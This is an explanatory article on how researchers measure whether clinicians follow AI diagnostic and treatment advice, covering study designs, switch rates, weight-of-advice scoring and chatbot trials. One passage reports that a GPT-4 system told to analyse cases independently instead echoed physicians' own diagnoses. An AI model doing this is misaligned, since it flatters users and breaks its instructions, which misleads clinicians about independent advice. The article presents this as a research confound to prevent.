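# Measuring whether clinicians follow AI advice, in diagnosis and in treatment

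## What advice-taking means and what it is meant to show

Advice-taking is the change in a person's decision caused by someone else's recommendation. In medicine, the recommendation may come from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which is software that might suggest a diagnosis from a scan, estimate a risk, or propose a dose or treatment. The clinician makes the final decision. Researchers measure how far clinicians follow AI advice because accurate advice does little for patients if clinicians disregard it, and following inaccurate advice can harm them. Counting how often clinicians agree with the AI is not enough, since a clinician may have reached the same decision without it.

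### One lesion, one recommendation

Suppose a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and chooses 70 on a slider that runs from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The AI's estimate, 83, then appears beside hers, and she moves to 80. She later rates her trust in the system at 4 out of 5, and a biopsy shows the lesion to be benign. The 70 and the 83 come from an illustration of the task in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 223 dermatologists each made 24 decisions of this kind. The rest of the example is invented.

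An observer has now recorded the initial answer (70), the advice (83), the final answer (80), the stated trust (4) and the patient's outcome (benign). Measuring agreement requires only the advice and the final answer, which agree here because both point to cancer. Measuring advice-taking also requires the initial answer. The clinician moved ten of the thirteen points between her initial answer and the AI's, a fraction that researchers call the weight of advice, but her diagnosis didn't change because 70 already meant "probably malignant". Strictly, the ten points count as advice-taking only if the advice moved her, and a second look at the photograph might have caused part of the change.

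Trust is the clinician's belief that the AI is dependable, which she reports or researchers infer. Reliance is acting on the AI's advice, and advice-taking is a behavioural measure of it. Performance is how well her final answer matches the biopsy result, regardless of the AI's advice. Her final answer was wrong, and slightly more wrong than her answer before she saw the AI's estimate.

Three clinicians who see the same lesion and get the same advice might leave quite different records. The table uses the cut-offs of Küper and colleagues, who counted answers above 60 as malignant and answers of 40 or below as benign.

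| Clinician | Initial answer | Final answer | Stated trust (1–5) | Agrees with the AI? | Moved by the advice? | Right, given the biopsy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 30 | 30 | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| C | 30 | 75 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

Clinician A agrees with the AI but did not need its advice to reach the answer. This is the most common pattern in the 5,352 decisions that Küper and colleagues collected. The advice and the final answer were both correct in 2,986 of them. In 2,847 of those (95%), the dermatologist had been correct before seeing the advice; in the other 139, the dermatologist changed a wrong answer to the correct one. A study that recorded only final answers would have credited the AI with all 2,986. Küper and colleagues, following an earlier scheme, label the 2,847 cases "beneficial reliance", but the data cannot show that the dermatologists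 relied on the advice in these cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also object in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, that agreement does not show how the advice influenced anyone.

Clinician A may have relied on the AI in a way that the slider does not register, for example by skipping a second opinion because the AI agreed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Counting only changed answers therefore tends to understate reliance, because it misses any checks clinicians skip once the AI has confirmed their view.

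### Trust and action come apart

Clinician B trusts the system but does not follow it, just as a person can think a colleague generally sound and still disagree about a particular patient. In cancer treatment, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* describes clinicians who believe in an AI system, weigh its recommendations case by case, and may keep their own plan when they see no benefit to the patient. Among the dermatologists, trust predicted reliance only weakly. Küper and colleagues found that scores on a five-item trust questionnaire explained 5.8% of the variation in how far participants moved towards the advice. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether clinicians follow advice.

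Clinician C does the reverse and acts on advice from a system she rates poorly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary reasons people might do this, such as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. The clearest clinical example is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). In this study, 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, accepted or rejected an AI recommendation in each of 21 short written cases and rated their trust in it. About half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong ones roughly 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748).

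Two features of the study limit what that result can show. The trust score averaged three questions, one of which asked how likely the participant was to act on the recommendation, so it partly measured intended reliance. More seriously, participants gave no initial answer, and some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it without the AI. The 374 acceptances therefore show that lower trust does not guarantee rejection, but not how many people the AI misled.

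Answering that last question requires knowing the clinician's initial answer, which the dermatology data include. In 569 decisions, the dermatologist began with the correct answer and then saw incorrect advice, and in 82 of these, about one in seven, the final answer was wrong. These are cases of over-reliance, which means following advice that the clinician should have rejected. Under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that the clinician should have followed, was much more frequent in this experiment. Dermatologists who began with a wrong answer and saw correct advice stayed wrong in 1,245 of 1,384 decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is better than one's own answer and keeping one's own answer otherwise. Whether more advice-taking is better therefore depends on the quality of the advice and on how well the clinician would have done alone.

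### Where the method comes from

The sequence of initial answer, advice and final answer is older than medical AI. It comes from the judge-advisor system, a psychology experiment that dates from Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The experiment models a common situation in which one person, the judge, is responsible for a decision and another, the advisor, only supplies an opinion. According to Treffenstädt (2017), *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, earlier research did not fit this situation, because studies of group decisions mostly looked at equal partners and studies of individual decisions left other people out.

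In the usual version, the judge answers a question alone, then sees the advisor's answer and gives a final one. The first answer serves as an estimate of what the judge would have decided without advice. Treffenstädt reports that, for choices between options, researchers usually scored the proportion of final decisions that matched the advice. This score measures agreement, so it has the weakness already described, and it is coarse when each participant makes only a few decisions. Many researchers have therefore preferred questions with numerical answers, where they can calculate how far the judge moved from the first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

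In many of these experiments, no advisor was present, and the judge saw numbers that came from a computer or from earlier participants. Treffenstädt regards this as a defect because it removes the social side of advice. The absence of a live advisor also made the method easy to adapt for studying AI, since an algorithm could replace the advisor with almost no change to the procedure. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge in such AI studies to around 2020.

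The method transfers to clinicians more safely than the findings do, because how much advice a student takes is weak evidence of how much a clinician, who must answer for the result, would take. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They described the typical laboratory participant as a student or layperson who receives advice without asking for it, decides within minutes, and has at most a small payment at stake. Their review deliberately left out applied research on medical advice. The AI literature has a similar bias. Raees and Papangelis analysed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them recruited novices.

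The judge-advisor experiment is harder to apply to conversational AI. It assumes that the person's own answer is separate from the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this may not hold when someone works through a problem with a chatbot, because the system can influence how the question is framed several exchanges before the person decides.

### Diagnosis, treatment and the reference standard

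Some clinical studies of advice-taking look at advice about diagnosis, such as whether a lesion is malignant or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Others look at advice about treatment, such as which drug to give, what dose to use, or whether to operate.

To decide whether a clinician was right to follow diagnostic advice, researchers need a reference standard, meaning the test result, follow-up or expert verdict that a study treats as the correct answer. In the example, the biopsy is the reference standard. Choudhury and colleagues used an expert verdict. A language model drafted the fictional cases with their diagnoses, the researchers checked them against a textbook, and a physician finalised them. Any error in the reference standard also distorts the score. If the standard wrongly marks advice as correct, a clinician who rejects that advice will appear to have under-relied.

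Researchers can detect the influence of AI advice on treatment decisions without knowing which treatment is correct. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw a list of AI-suggested options with clinicians who had no AI. Those who saw the list chose one of its plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those without AI, so the advice changed what clinicians did. It is harder to determine whether the advice improved their decisions, since several plans may be defensible for the same patient.

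### What clinical studies have measured so far

The best available count comes from Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Their paper is a scoping review, meaning a survey of what a field has studied and how. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English published between June 2013 and 1 May 2025, screened 5,850 articles and kept 45. To qualify, a study had to

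- collect data on health professionals using an AI system, in an experiment or in practice, for a task within their expertise;
- measure the professionals' attitudes, their actions or their performance;
- test whether some further factor, such as experience or an explanation from the AI, affected one of these;
- include at least 30 decision-makers.

Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnostic tasks, three concerned prescribing, and three concerned triage or risk assessment. The remaining three dealt with screening, surgical guidance and the decision to call emergency services. Only two studies took place in real clinical settings, and the rest used surveys and simulations. In 12 studies the AI itself was simulated, and the researchers wrote or controlled its advice.

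Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, usually as the percentage of correct decisions, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions. The most common measure of action was agreement, used in eight studies. Five used a form of the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements with the AI in which the clinician switched to its answer, and two used the weight of advice. So only seven of the 45 studies measured change from an initial answer.

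Performance scores alone do not show whether clinicians followed advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to a chatbot did no better on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without it, although the chatbot alone outperformed them. The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them, or they may never have got those answers from the chatbot. Because these problems call for different remedies, Jackson and colleagues recommend that studies measure attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies had done.

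Their counts describe a selected part of the literature. The 30-person minimum suits their aim of learning how clinicians differ from one another, which a handful of participants cannot show. But it was the most common reason for exclusion at the full-text stage, removing 222 papers. Some of those may have measured advice-taking well, with a few specialists each judging many cases. The requirement for a further factor excluded another 209, and could rule out a study that only measured how often clinicians changed their minds. The search date also limits what the counts cover. Only three of the included studies used large language models, and the work on nurses and on sepsis described above appeared more than a year after the search closed.

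## Designing a study that separates influence from agreement

To measure advice-taking, researchers must estimate what a clinician would have decided about the same patient without the advice. They cannot observe this once the clinician has seen the advice, so they need a substitute. The substitute can be the clinician's own earlier answer about that patient, the answers of other clinicians who had no advice, or the same clinician's unaided answers about other patients, and each introduces a different bias.

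### Before and after advice

A before-and-after design follows the same sequence as the judge-advisor experiments. It records each clinician's changes, so researchers can see who moved towards or away from the advice.

Some clinicians who switch to the AI's option after seeing its advice would have switched anyway. Suppose that 30 clinicians initially disagree with the AI and 12 of them switch to its option after seeing the advice. If 4 of the 30 would have switched after simply reviewing the case again, the advice accounts for only 8 of the 12 switches. To estimate how many would have switched without advice, researchers need a control group that answers twice without seeing any.

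Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can make clinicians less likely to follow its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while others had to record provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed.

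Fogliato and colleagues draw on earlier psychological research to suggest why clinicians may be less influenced by advice that arrives after they have made a judgement. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and people tend to favour evidence that supports what they already think. *The Devil's Advocate*, a crossover experiment with 30 physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation), adds that late advice openly contradicts the doctor's earlier judgement, which may threaten a senior expert's standing. A before-and-after study may therefore underestimate the influence of an AI whose output appears alongside the case from the start.

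### Separate groups, and what 80% agreement means

In a parallel-group design, researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without advice. The difference between the groups estimates the average effect of the advice. Clinicians don't have to give a first answer before seeing the advice, so the result can't be distorted by their tendency to reconsider that answer or stick to it. The main drawback is that the groups must be large, because differences in clinicians' skill can otherwise hide a modest effect.

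Suppose that unaided clinicians choose the AI's option in 70% of cases and aided clinicians choose it in 80%. Agreement with the AI is 80%, but the advice raised it by only 10 percentage points. In the 70% of cases where clinicians would have chosen that option anyway, the advice had no disagreement to convert. It is more informative to compare the 10 points with the 30% of cases in which clinicians would have disagreed:

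(aided agreement − unaided agreement) ÷ (1 − unaided agreement) = (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 1/3

Economists use this formula to estimate the "persuasion rate", which *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines as the share of people who do what a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. The formula gives 27% for the sepsis experiment described earlier.

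The conversion rate is exactly one third only if the advice never turns a clinician away from the AI's option. Some clinicians may react against the advice, perhaps because the AI's explanation exposes a weakness in its reasoning. In that case the formula gives a minimum, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) shows. The table gives three ways agreement could rise from 70 to 80 decisions out of 100.

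| Decisions that switch to the AI's option | Decisions driven away from it | Agreement with advice | Share of the 30 disagreements converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 33% |
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 50% |
| 30 | 20 | 80 | 100% |

A parallel-group study cannot distinguish between these cases. It shows that the advice converted a net third of the disagreements, but the number of individual conversions could be anywhere from 10 to 30. A before-and-after study records changes in both directions, but it cannot separate changes caused by the advice from those clinicians would have made anyway on second thought.

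Combining the designs helps separate influence from agreement. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses under three conditions: with advice after an initial diagnosis, with advice alongside the clinical information, and without advice. Adding a group that answers twice without advice would also measure how often physicians change their diagnoses on their own.

### The same clinician with and without advice

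In a crossover design, every clinician works under all the conditions, usually on different patients. Researchers rotate the cases so that each one appears with advice for some clinicians and without it for others. Comparing each clinician with herself removes much of the noise from differences in skill, and she has no first answer to defend. The design still measures only an average effect, because no clinician answers the same case both with and without advice.

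The main risk is carry-over from one condition to the next. A radiologist who has just read twenty X-rays with an AI that keeps flagging small nodules may look harder for nodules in the next twenty. Her unaided answers then resemble the AI's, and the measured effect shrinks. Randomising the order balances practice and fatigue between the conditions, but it does not remove habits picked up from the AI. As a check, researchers can analyse only the first block of cases from each clinician, which amounts to a smaller parallel-group study.

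Researchers can also have each clinician judge the same cases twice, several weeks apart, once with advice and once without. This shows how each clinician's judgments change, provided that she has forgotten the cases and any advice she saw. Some of the changes will still come from ordinary inconsistency.

### Choosing cases and planting errors

Advice can change a clinician's decision only when it differs from what she would have chosen anyway, so a study full of easy cases yields little information. In the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, only 1,953 of the 5,352 decisions began with either the dermatologist or the AI right and the other wrong. Only those decisions could show whether dermatologists recognised the better answer.

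Rare findings also inflate agreement. In the X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used, only 91 of 1,320 possible findings were present, and every answer on the form was set to "no" by default. A radiologist who left the form untouched would have agreed with a perfectly accurate AI 93% of the time. To make the task harder, the researchers included more of the images on which an earlier panel of radiologists had disagreed. This makes influence easier to detect, but the resulting agreement rate does not represent routine practice.

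To measure over-reliance, researchers need enough cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes one error in 20 cases on average, so researchers often add more errors deliberately, as Choudhury and colleagues did.

The proportion of the AI's advice that is wrong affects how often clinicians adopt it overall, even if their behaviour stays the same. Suppose that clinicians who disagree with the AI adopt its advice 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If half of the disputed advice is wrong, they adopt 40% of it overall. If a tenth is wrong, they adopt 56%. Studies should therefore report the two rates separately, but only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed separated their results by whether the advice was correct. Participants may also learn to distrust an AI that is often wrong, in which case even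 the separate rates would not apply to a more accurate one.

### Real or simulated AI, and what participants know about it

A real AI's errors may fall mostly on difficult cases, where clinicians are also more likely to be wrong. A study that relies on those errors can confuse the effect of bad advice with the effect of a hard case. With simulated advice, researchers can write a correct and an incorrect recommendation for the same patient and randomly decide which one each clinician sees. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model that the radiologists' employer was considering deploying.

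A chatbot may also give participants different advice. In a 2026 trial described below, a chatbot gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same written case. Researchers can save one reply and show it to everyone, but then participants can't question the chatbot.

What researchers tell participants about the AI can also affect how they respond to its advice. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the AI's confidence scores might not match real frequencies and tested their understanding before the task began. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which sharing an AI's performance figures increased clinicians' trust, and another in which advice phrased as an instruction produced more agreement than neutral information. Every group that receives advice should get the same wording, unless the experiment is testing the effect of such information.

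An AI that is 90% accurate on ordinary patients will probably do worse on cases chosen for their difficulty. If researchers tell clinicians the 90% figure, some apparent over-reliance will be a reasonable response to that figure.

### Allowing for repeated answers

A study in which 20 clinicians each judge 40 cases produces 800 answers, but they are not 800 independent pieces of evidence. A clinician who distrusts the AI on one case will probably distrust it on the next. When researchers compare separate groups, they can approximate the loss of information with this formula:

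effective number of answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (cases per clinician − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clinicians. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) assumed values between 0.05 and 0.15 when they planned the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. At 0.15, the 800 answers carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. Recruiting more clinicians therefore usually adds more information than giving each one more cases.

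Answers about the same case also resemble one another, because some cases are harder than others. A mixed-effects model can allow for both kinds of similarity:

score = overall average + effect of AI + clinician's tendency + difficulty of the case + remaining variation

Goh and colleagues treated the clinicians and the cases as samples from larger populations. If researchers instead estimate a separate fixed value for each case, they adjust for its difficulty, but their conclusions strictly apply only to the cases in the study. In a crossover study, the statistical model should also let the effect of AI differ between clinicians.

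### Trials of access to a chatbot

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six written diagnostic cases. Half could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half could also use the AI model GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, its median score was 92%.

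The trial measured the effect of having access to a chatbot. A physician with access takes the chatbot's advice only if she opens it, asks a question that produces a recommendation, reads the reply and changes her decision because of it. The surviving transcripts, from 22 physicians, show that all of them used the chatbot. But they wrote their own questions, while the 92% score came from a prompt that the researchers had refined. The trial did not record the physicians' initial answers or score whether their final answers followed the chatbot's replies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, therefore treats poor prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions as untested explanations.

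Clinicians who can use a chatbot however they like may never ask it for a recommendation. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied 12 clinicians working through complex cases. When the clinicians could use a chatbot freely, they mostly looked up information or scanned the reply for a detail that confirmed their view.

Giving physicians access to a chatbot doesn't ensure that they see its recommendation. Jun and Lee draw the same distinction between offering someone a free newspaper subscription and getting them to read the paper. Suppose that access raises agreement with the chatbot's recommendation from 70% to 80%, but only half of the physicians with access obtain that recommendation. Out of 100 physicians, 30 would have disagreed without access, and access changes the decisions of 10 of them, or one third. If the physicians who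 obtained the recommendation would otherwise have disagreed as often as the rest, they include only 15 of those 30, so the recommendation changed 10 decisions out of 15, or two thirds. This calculation assumes that access affected agreement only through the recommendation and that it led no physician to disagree who would otherwise have agreed.

The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), tested management reasoning, which covers decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. It randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

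This gain may not have come entirely from the advice. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the scoring gave credit for reasonable suggestions without penalising wrong ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues acknowledged that longer answers alone might have earned more points. The difference fell to 5.4 points after they adjusted for time and to 3.7 points after they adjusted for length. These adjustments cannot isolate the effect of advice, because using the chatbot may have changed time and length too. As a better test, the researchers suggested adding a group that would pause and consider other factors without AI.

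The difference between the two trials' results does not show that chatbots help more with management than with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, notes that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot could explain it. Both trials also tested GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what physicians could achieve with current models.

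### AI before or after the clinician

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, exposed physicians to advice more uniformly. Their customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case and then compared its analysis with the physician's. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then revised or kept them. The cases and scoring scheme were the same as in the 2024 diagnostic trial.

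Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. After adjustment, the AI-first group's final score was 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a smaller effect of order remains possible. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, but this was a secondary comparison.

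Both gains were measured against the 75% that physicians in the answer-first group scored before seeing the AI's advice. The AI-first group's gain is therefore a difference between separate groups, while the answer-first group's 7-point gain is a before-and-after change that includes any improvement a second look alone would have produced. The answer-first physicians also knew they could revise their answers later. If this made them less careful at first, the baseline was too low and both gains are overstated.

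After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, a split that an average would hide. These scores measure quality, so they do not show how often physicians adopted a particular suggestion.

Gains were larger than in the 2024 trial, which Everett and colleagues attribute to the customised system. That is plausible, since every physician was supposed to receive a full analysis, but the later trial also recruited different physicians, who had more experience with chatbots. It assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, but its statistical model accounted only for individual physicians and cases, not for sessions.

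The order also affected the AI's advice. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed the same cases without the answers. Advice that repeats the clinician's first answer raises agreement without changing anyone's mind, and it leaves fewer disagreements in which to measure influence. Researchers can prevent this by generating and saving the advice before the system receives the clinician's answer.

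## Scoring how far a clinician's answer moves

Researchers calculate a score from the clinician's initial answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer. The usual score is the switch rate when clinicians choose between categories, such as diagnoses, and the weight of advice when they give numbers, such as probabilities of disease. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither score shows whether clinicians were right to change their answer, because neither takes the correct answer into account.

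### Switching between categories

The switch rate covers only the cases in which the clinician and the AI began with different answers:

switch rate = cases in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which her initial answer differed from the AI's

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of reliance on AI that makes systematic errors, also warns against inferring reliance from cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer.

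In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The main choice was between chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), fluid in the middle ear, and neither. Three months later the same clinicians diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, this time with the AI's answer shown. Their initial diagnosis had differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. In 395 of these they switched to the AI's answer, a switch rate of 79%. In 90 they kept their initial diagnosis, and in 14 they gave a third answer.

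The measured difference between groups depends heavily on whether switches are counted as a share of all readings or only of those where the clinician first disagreed with the AI. Junior residents switched to the AI's answer in 188 of their 500 readings (38%), more than twice the rate for professors, who switched in 50 of their 300 (17%). But the juniors had also disagreed with the AI far more often to begin with. Among disagreements alone, juniors switched 80% of the time and professors 66%.

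Some of the 395 switches may not have been caused by the AI's advice. The clinicians also abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with, about 4% of all such diagnoses, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between one reading and the next. This variation probably produced some of the switches towards the AI's answer as well. We can't tell how many, because the study had no group that read the photographs twice without advice.

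### Dividing the movement by the gap

For numerical answers, the weight of advice expresses the clinician's movement as a fraction of the gap between her initial answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of disease at 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60%. The weight she gives the advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her initial answer, and 1 would mean she adopted the advice.

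Researchers would need a cut-off to score the same decision as a switch. If they count anything above 50% as a diagnosis, she switched from "no disease" to "disease". If they set the cut-off at 70%, she did not switch, although she moved just as far. The weight avoids this arbitrary choice, but it treats a move from 40% to 60% towards advice of 80% the same as a move from 4% to 6% towards advice of 8%.

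Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 general practitioners (GPs) 20 written cases each. For each case, the GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer, then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and answered again. The average weight was 0.54, meaning that the GPs moved, on average, just over halfway from their first estimate to QCancer's.

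Psychologists have often treated a weight of 0.5 as ideal and anything lower as a failure to use advice, because the average of two equally good judges' estimates tends to beat either estimate alone. This reasoning does not apply when an AI is more accurate than the clinician. Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight for their GPs was probably close to 1, so 0.54 was high compared with earlier experiments but still lower than would have been best for patients.

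### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight is a fraction whose denominator is the gap between the clinician's first answer and the AI's. When that gap is small, a slight change in her answer can produce a large change in the weight. The weight falls below 0 if she moves away from the AI's answer and rises above 1 if she moves past it.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight of advice |
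|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 80% | 30% | −0.25 |
| 78% | 80% | 84% | 3 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | undefined |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | undefined |

In the second row the clinician moved away from the advice. In the third she moved six points when the advice was two points away. This one decision would outweigh several ordinary ones in an average. In the last two rows the advice matched her initial answer, so the formula divides by zero whether or not she changed her mind.

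Researchers usually replace negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, and leave out the undefined cases. Pálfi and colleagues replaced 3% of their 3,140 responses and left out another 7%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, also left out every decision in which the advice was within five units of the initial answer.

These repairs have side effects. Suppose a clinician ignores the advice and her second answers shift at random, half of them a fifth of the way towards the advice and half the same distance away from it. Her average weight is 0, but replacing the negative weights with 0 raises it to 0.1, so she appears to have taken some advice. Leaving out the undefined cases removes every decision in which the AI's advice exactly matched the clinician's first answer.

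Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to avoid the division altogether. They treat the final answer as a weighted sum of the advice and the initial answer, and estimate the weight, w, from all the decisions together:

final answer = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial answer + error

Subtracting the initial answer from both sides shows what the regression does:

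movement = w × gap + error

The weights in the first and third rows of the table average (0.5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.75, which matches neither decision. Fitting the equation to the same two decisions by least squares gives 0.51, because a gap of two points provides almost no information about w. Decisions with no gap can stay in the data. They don't affect w, but they help show how much clinicians' answers vary for other reasons. Because this is a mixed-effects model, w can differ between clinicians and between cases, which shows how unevenly clinicians take advice. The equation can also include more than one source of advice. When participants in the forecasting experiment saw recommendations from two AI systems at once, they kept about a third of the weight on their own initial forecast.

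The two methods can give different results from the same experiment. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a regression weight of 0.55 and a conventional weight of advice of 0.41 for advice from what it calls a personal AI. Among the GPs, answers moved about 0.67 points further for each additional point of gap, while the average ratio was 0.54. An average of ratios counts every decision equally, while a regression gives wide gaps more influence. A regression weight from one study is therefore not directly comparable with an average ratio from another.

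### Half adopt and half ignore

An average weight of 0.5 among twenty clinicians can mean that ten adopted the advice and ten ignored it, or that all twenty moved halfway. A regression weight doesn't distinguish these cases either, unless the researchers look at how it varies across clinicians. The difference matters considerably to a hospital. If the AI is wrong, half of the first group would pass on its error in full, while everyone in the second group would pass on part of it.

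The GPs were closer to the first group. They kept their initial estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's in 27%. Only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so few were near the average of 0.54. Researchers who publish an average weight should also publish the distribution.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that builds this pattern in. It has two stages. In the first, the person declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight then has two parts:

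average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

Suppose that clinicians in one clinic decline the advice in 40% of decisions, adopt it in 20% and compromise in 40%, with an average weight of 0.5 when they compromise. The overall average weight is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40. In a second clinic, they decline in 10% of decisions, adopt in 10% and compromise in 80%, with an average weight of 0.375 when they compromise. The overall average is the same: 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.40. The two-stage model distinguishes the two clinics and lets researchers test whether a factor such as the clinician's experience affects the first stage, the second or both.

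Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an earlier set of experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. The difference arose because people adopted the algorithm's advice outright more often. Those who compromised moved no further towards the algorithm's advice than towards a person's.

They describe the first stage as a low-effort choice and the second as a high-effort one, but the recorded answers can't confirm this interpretation. A GP who types in the calculator's figure may have accepted it without thought, or may have reviewed the case and found that she had missed a symptom. The model also starts from the conventional ratio, so researchers still have to decide how to handle undefined weights and weights below 0 or above 1.

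### Percentages or odds

The weight also depends on the scale researchers use to measure movement. Suppose a doctor's estimate is 90% before she sees advice of 99%, and 95% afterwards. On the percentage scale, she has moved five of the nine points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.56.

The same three answers look different as odds, meaning the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that she does not. The doctor started at odds of 9 to 1, the advice was 99 to 1, and she ended at 19 to 1. The AI recommended multiplying the odds by eleven, and she roughly doubled them. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into distances:

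weight on log-odds = (ln 19 − ln 9) ÷ (ln 99 − ln 9) = 0.75 ÷ 2.40 = 0.31

So she moved more than halfway toward the advice on one scale and less than a third of the way on the other. The choice of scale matters less in the middle of the range. The doctor who moved from 40% to 60% on advice of 80% has a weight of 0.5 on percentages and 0.45 on log-odds.

Many clinical risks are close to 0% or 100%. Half of the cancer cases in the GP experiment had a calculated risk of about 4% or less. A GP who lowered an estimate from 20% to 10% after advice of 4% would have a weight of 0.63 when calculated on percentages and 0.45 when calculated on log-odds.

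The choice of scale depends on the question. Percentages suit a question about how many patients in a hundred have the disease. Log-odds suit a question about how strongly the clinician treated the advice as evidence, because Bayesian updating adds up evidence on that scale. Log-odds are infinite for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so they can't be used there. When answers cluster near either end, researchers can calculate the weight on both scales and check whether their conclusion changes.

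### Typical weights, and the effect of distance

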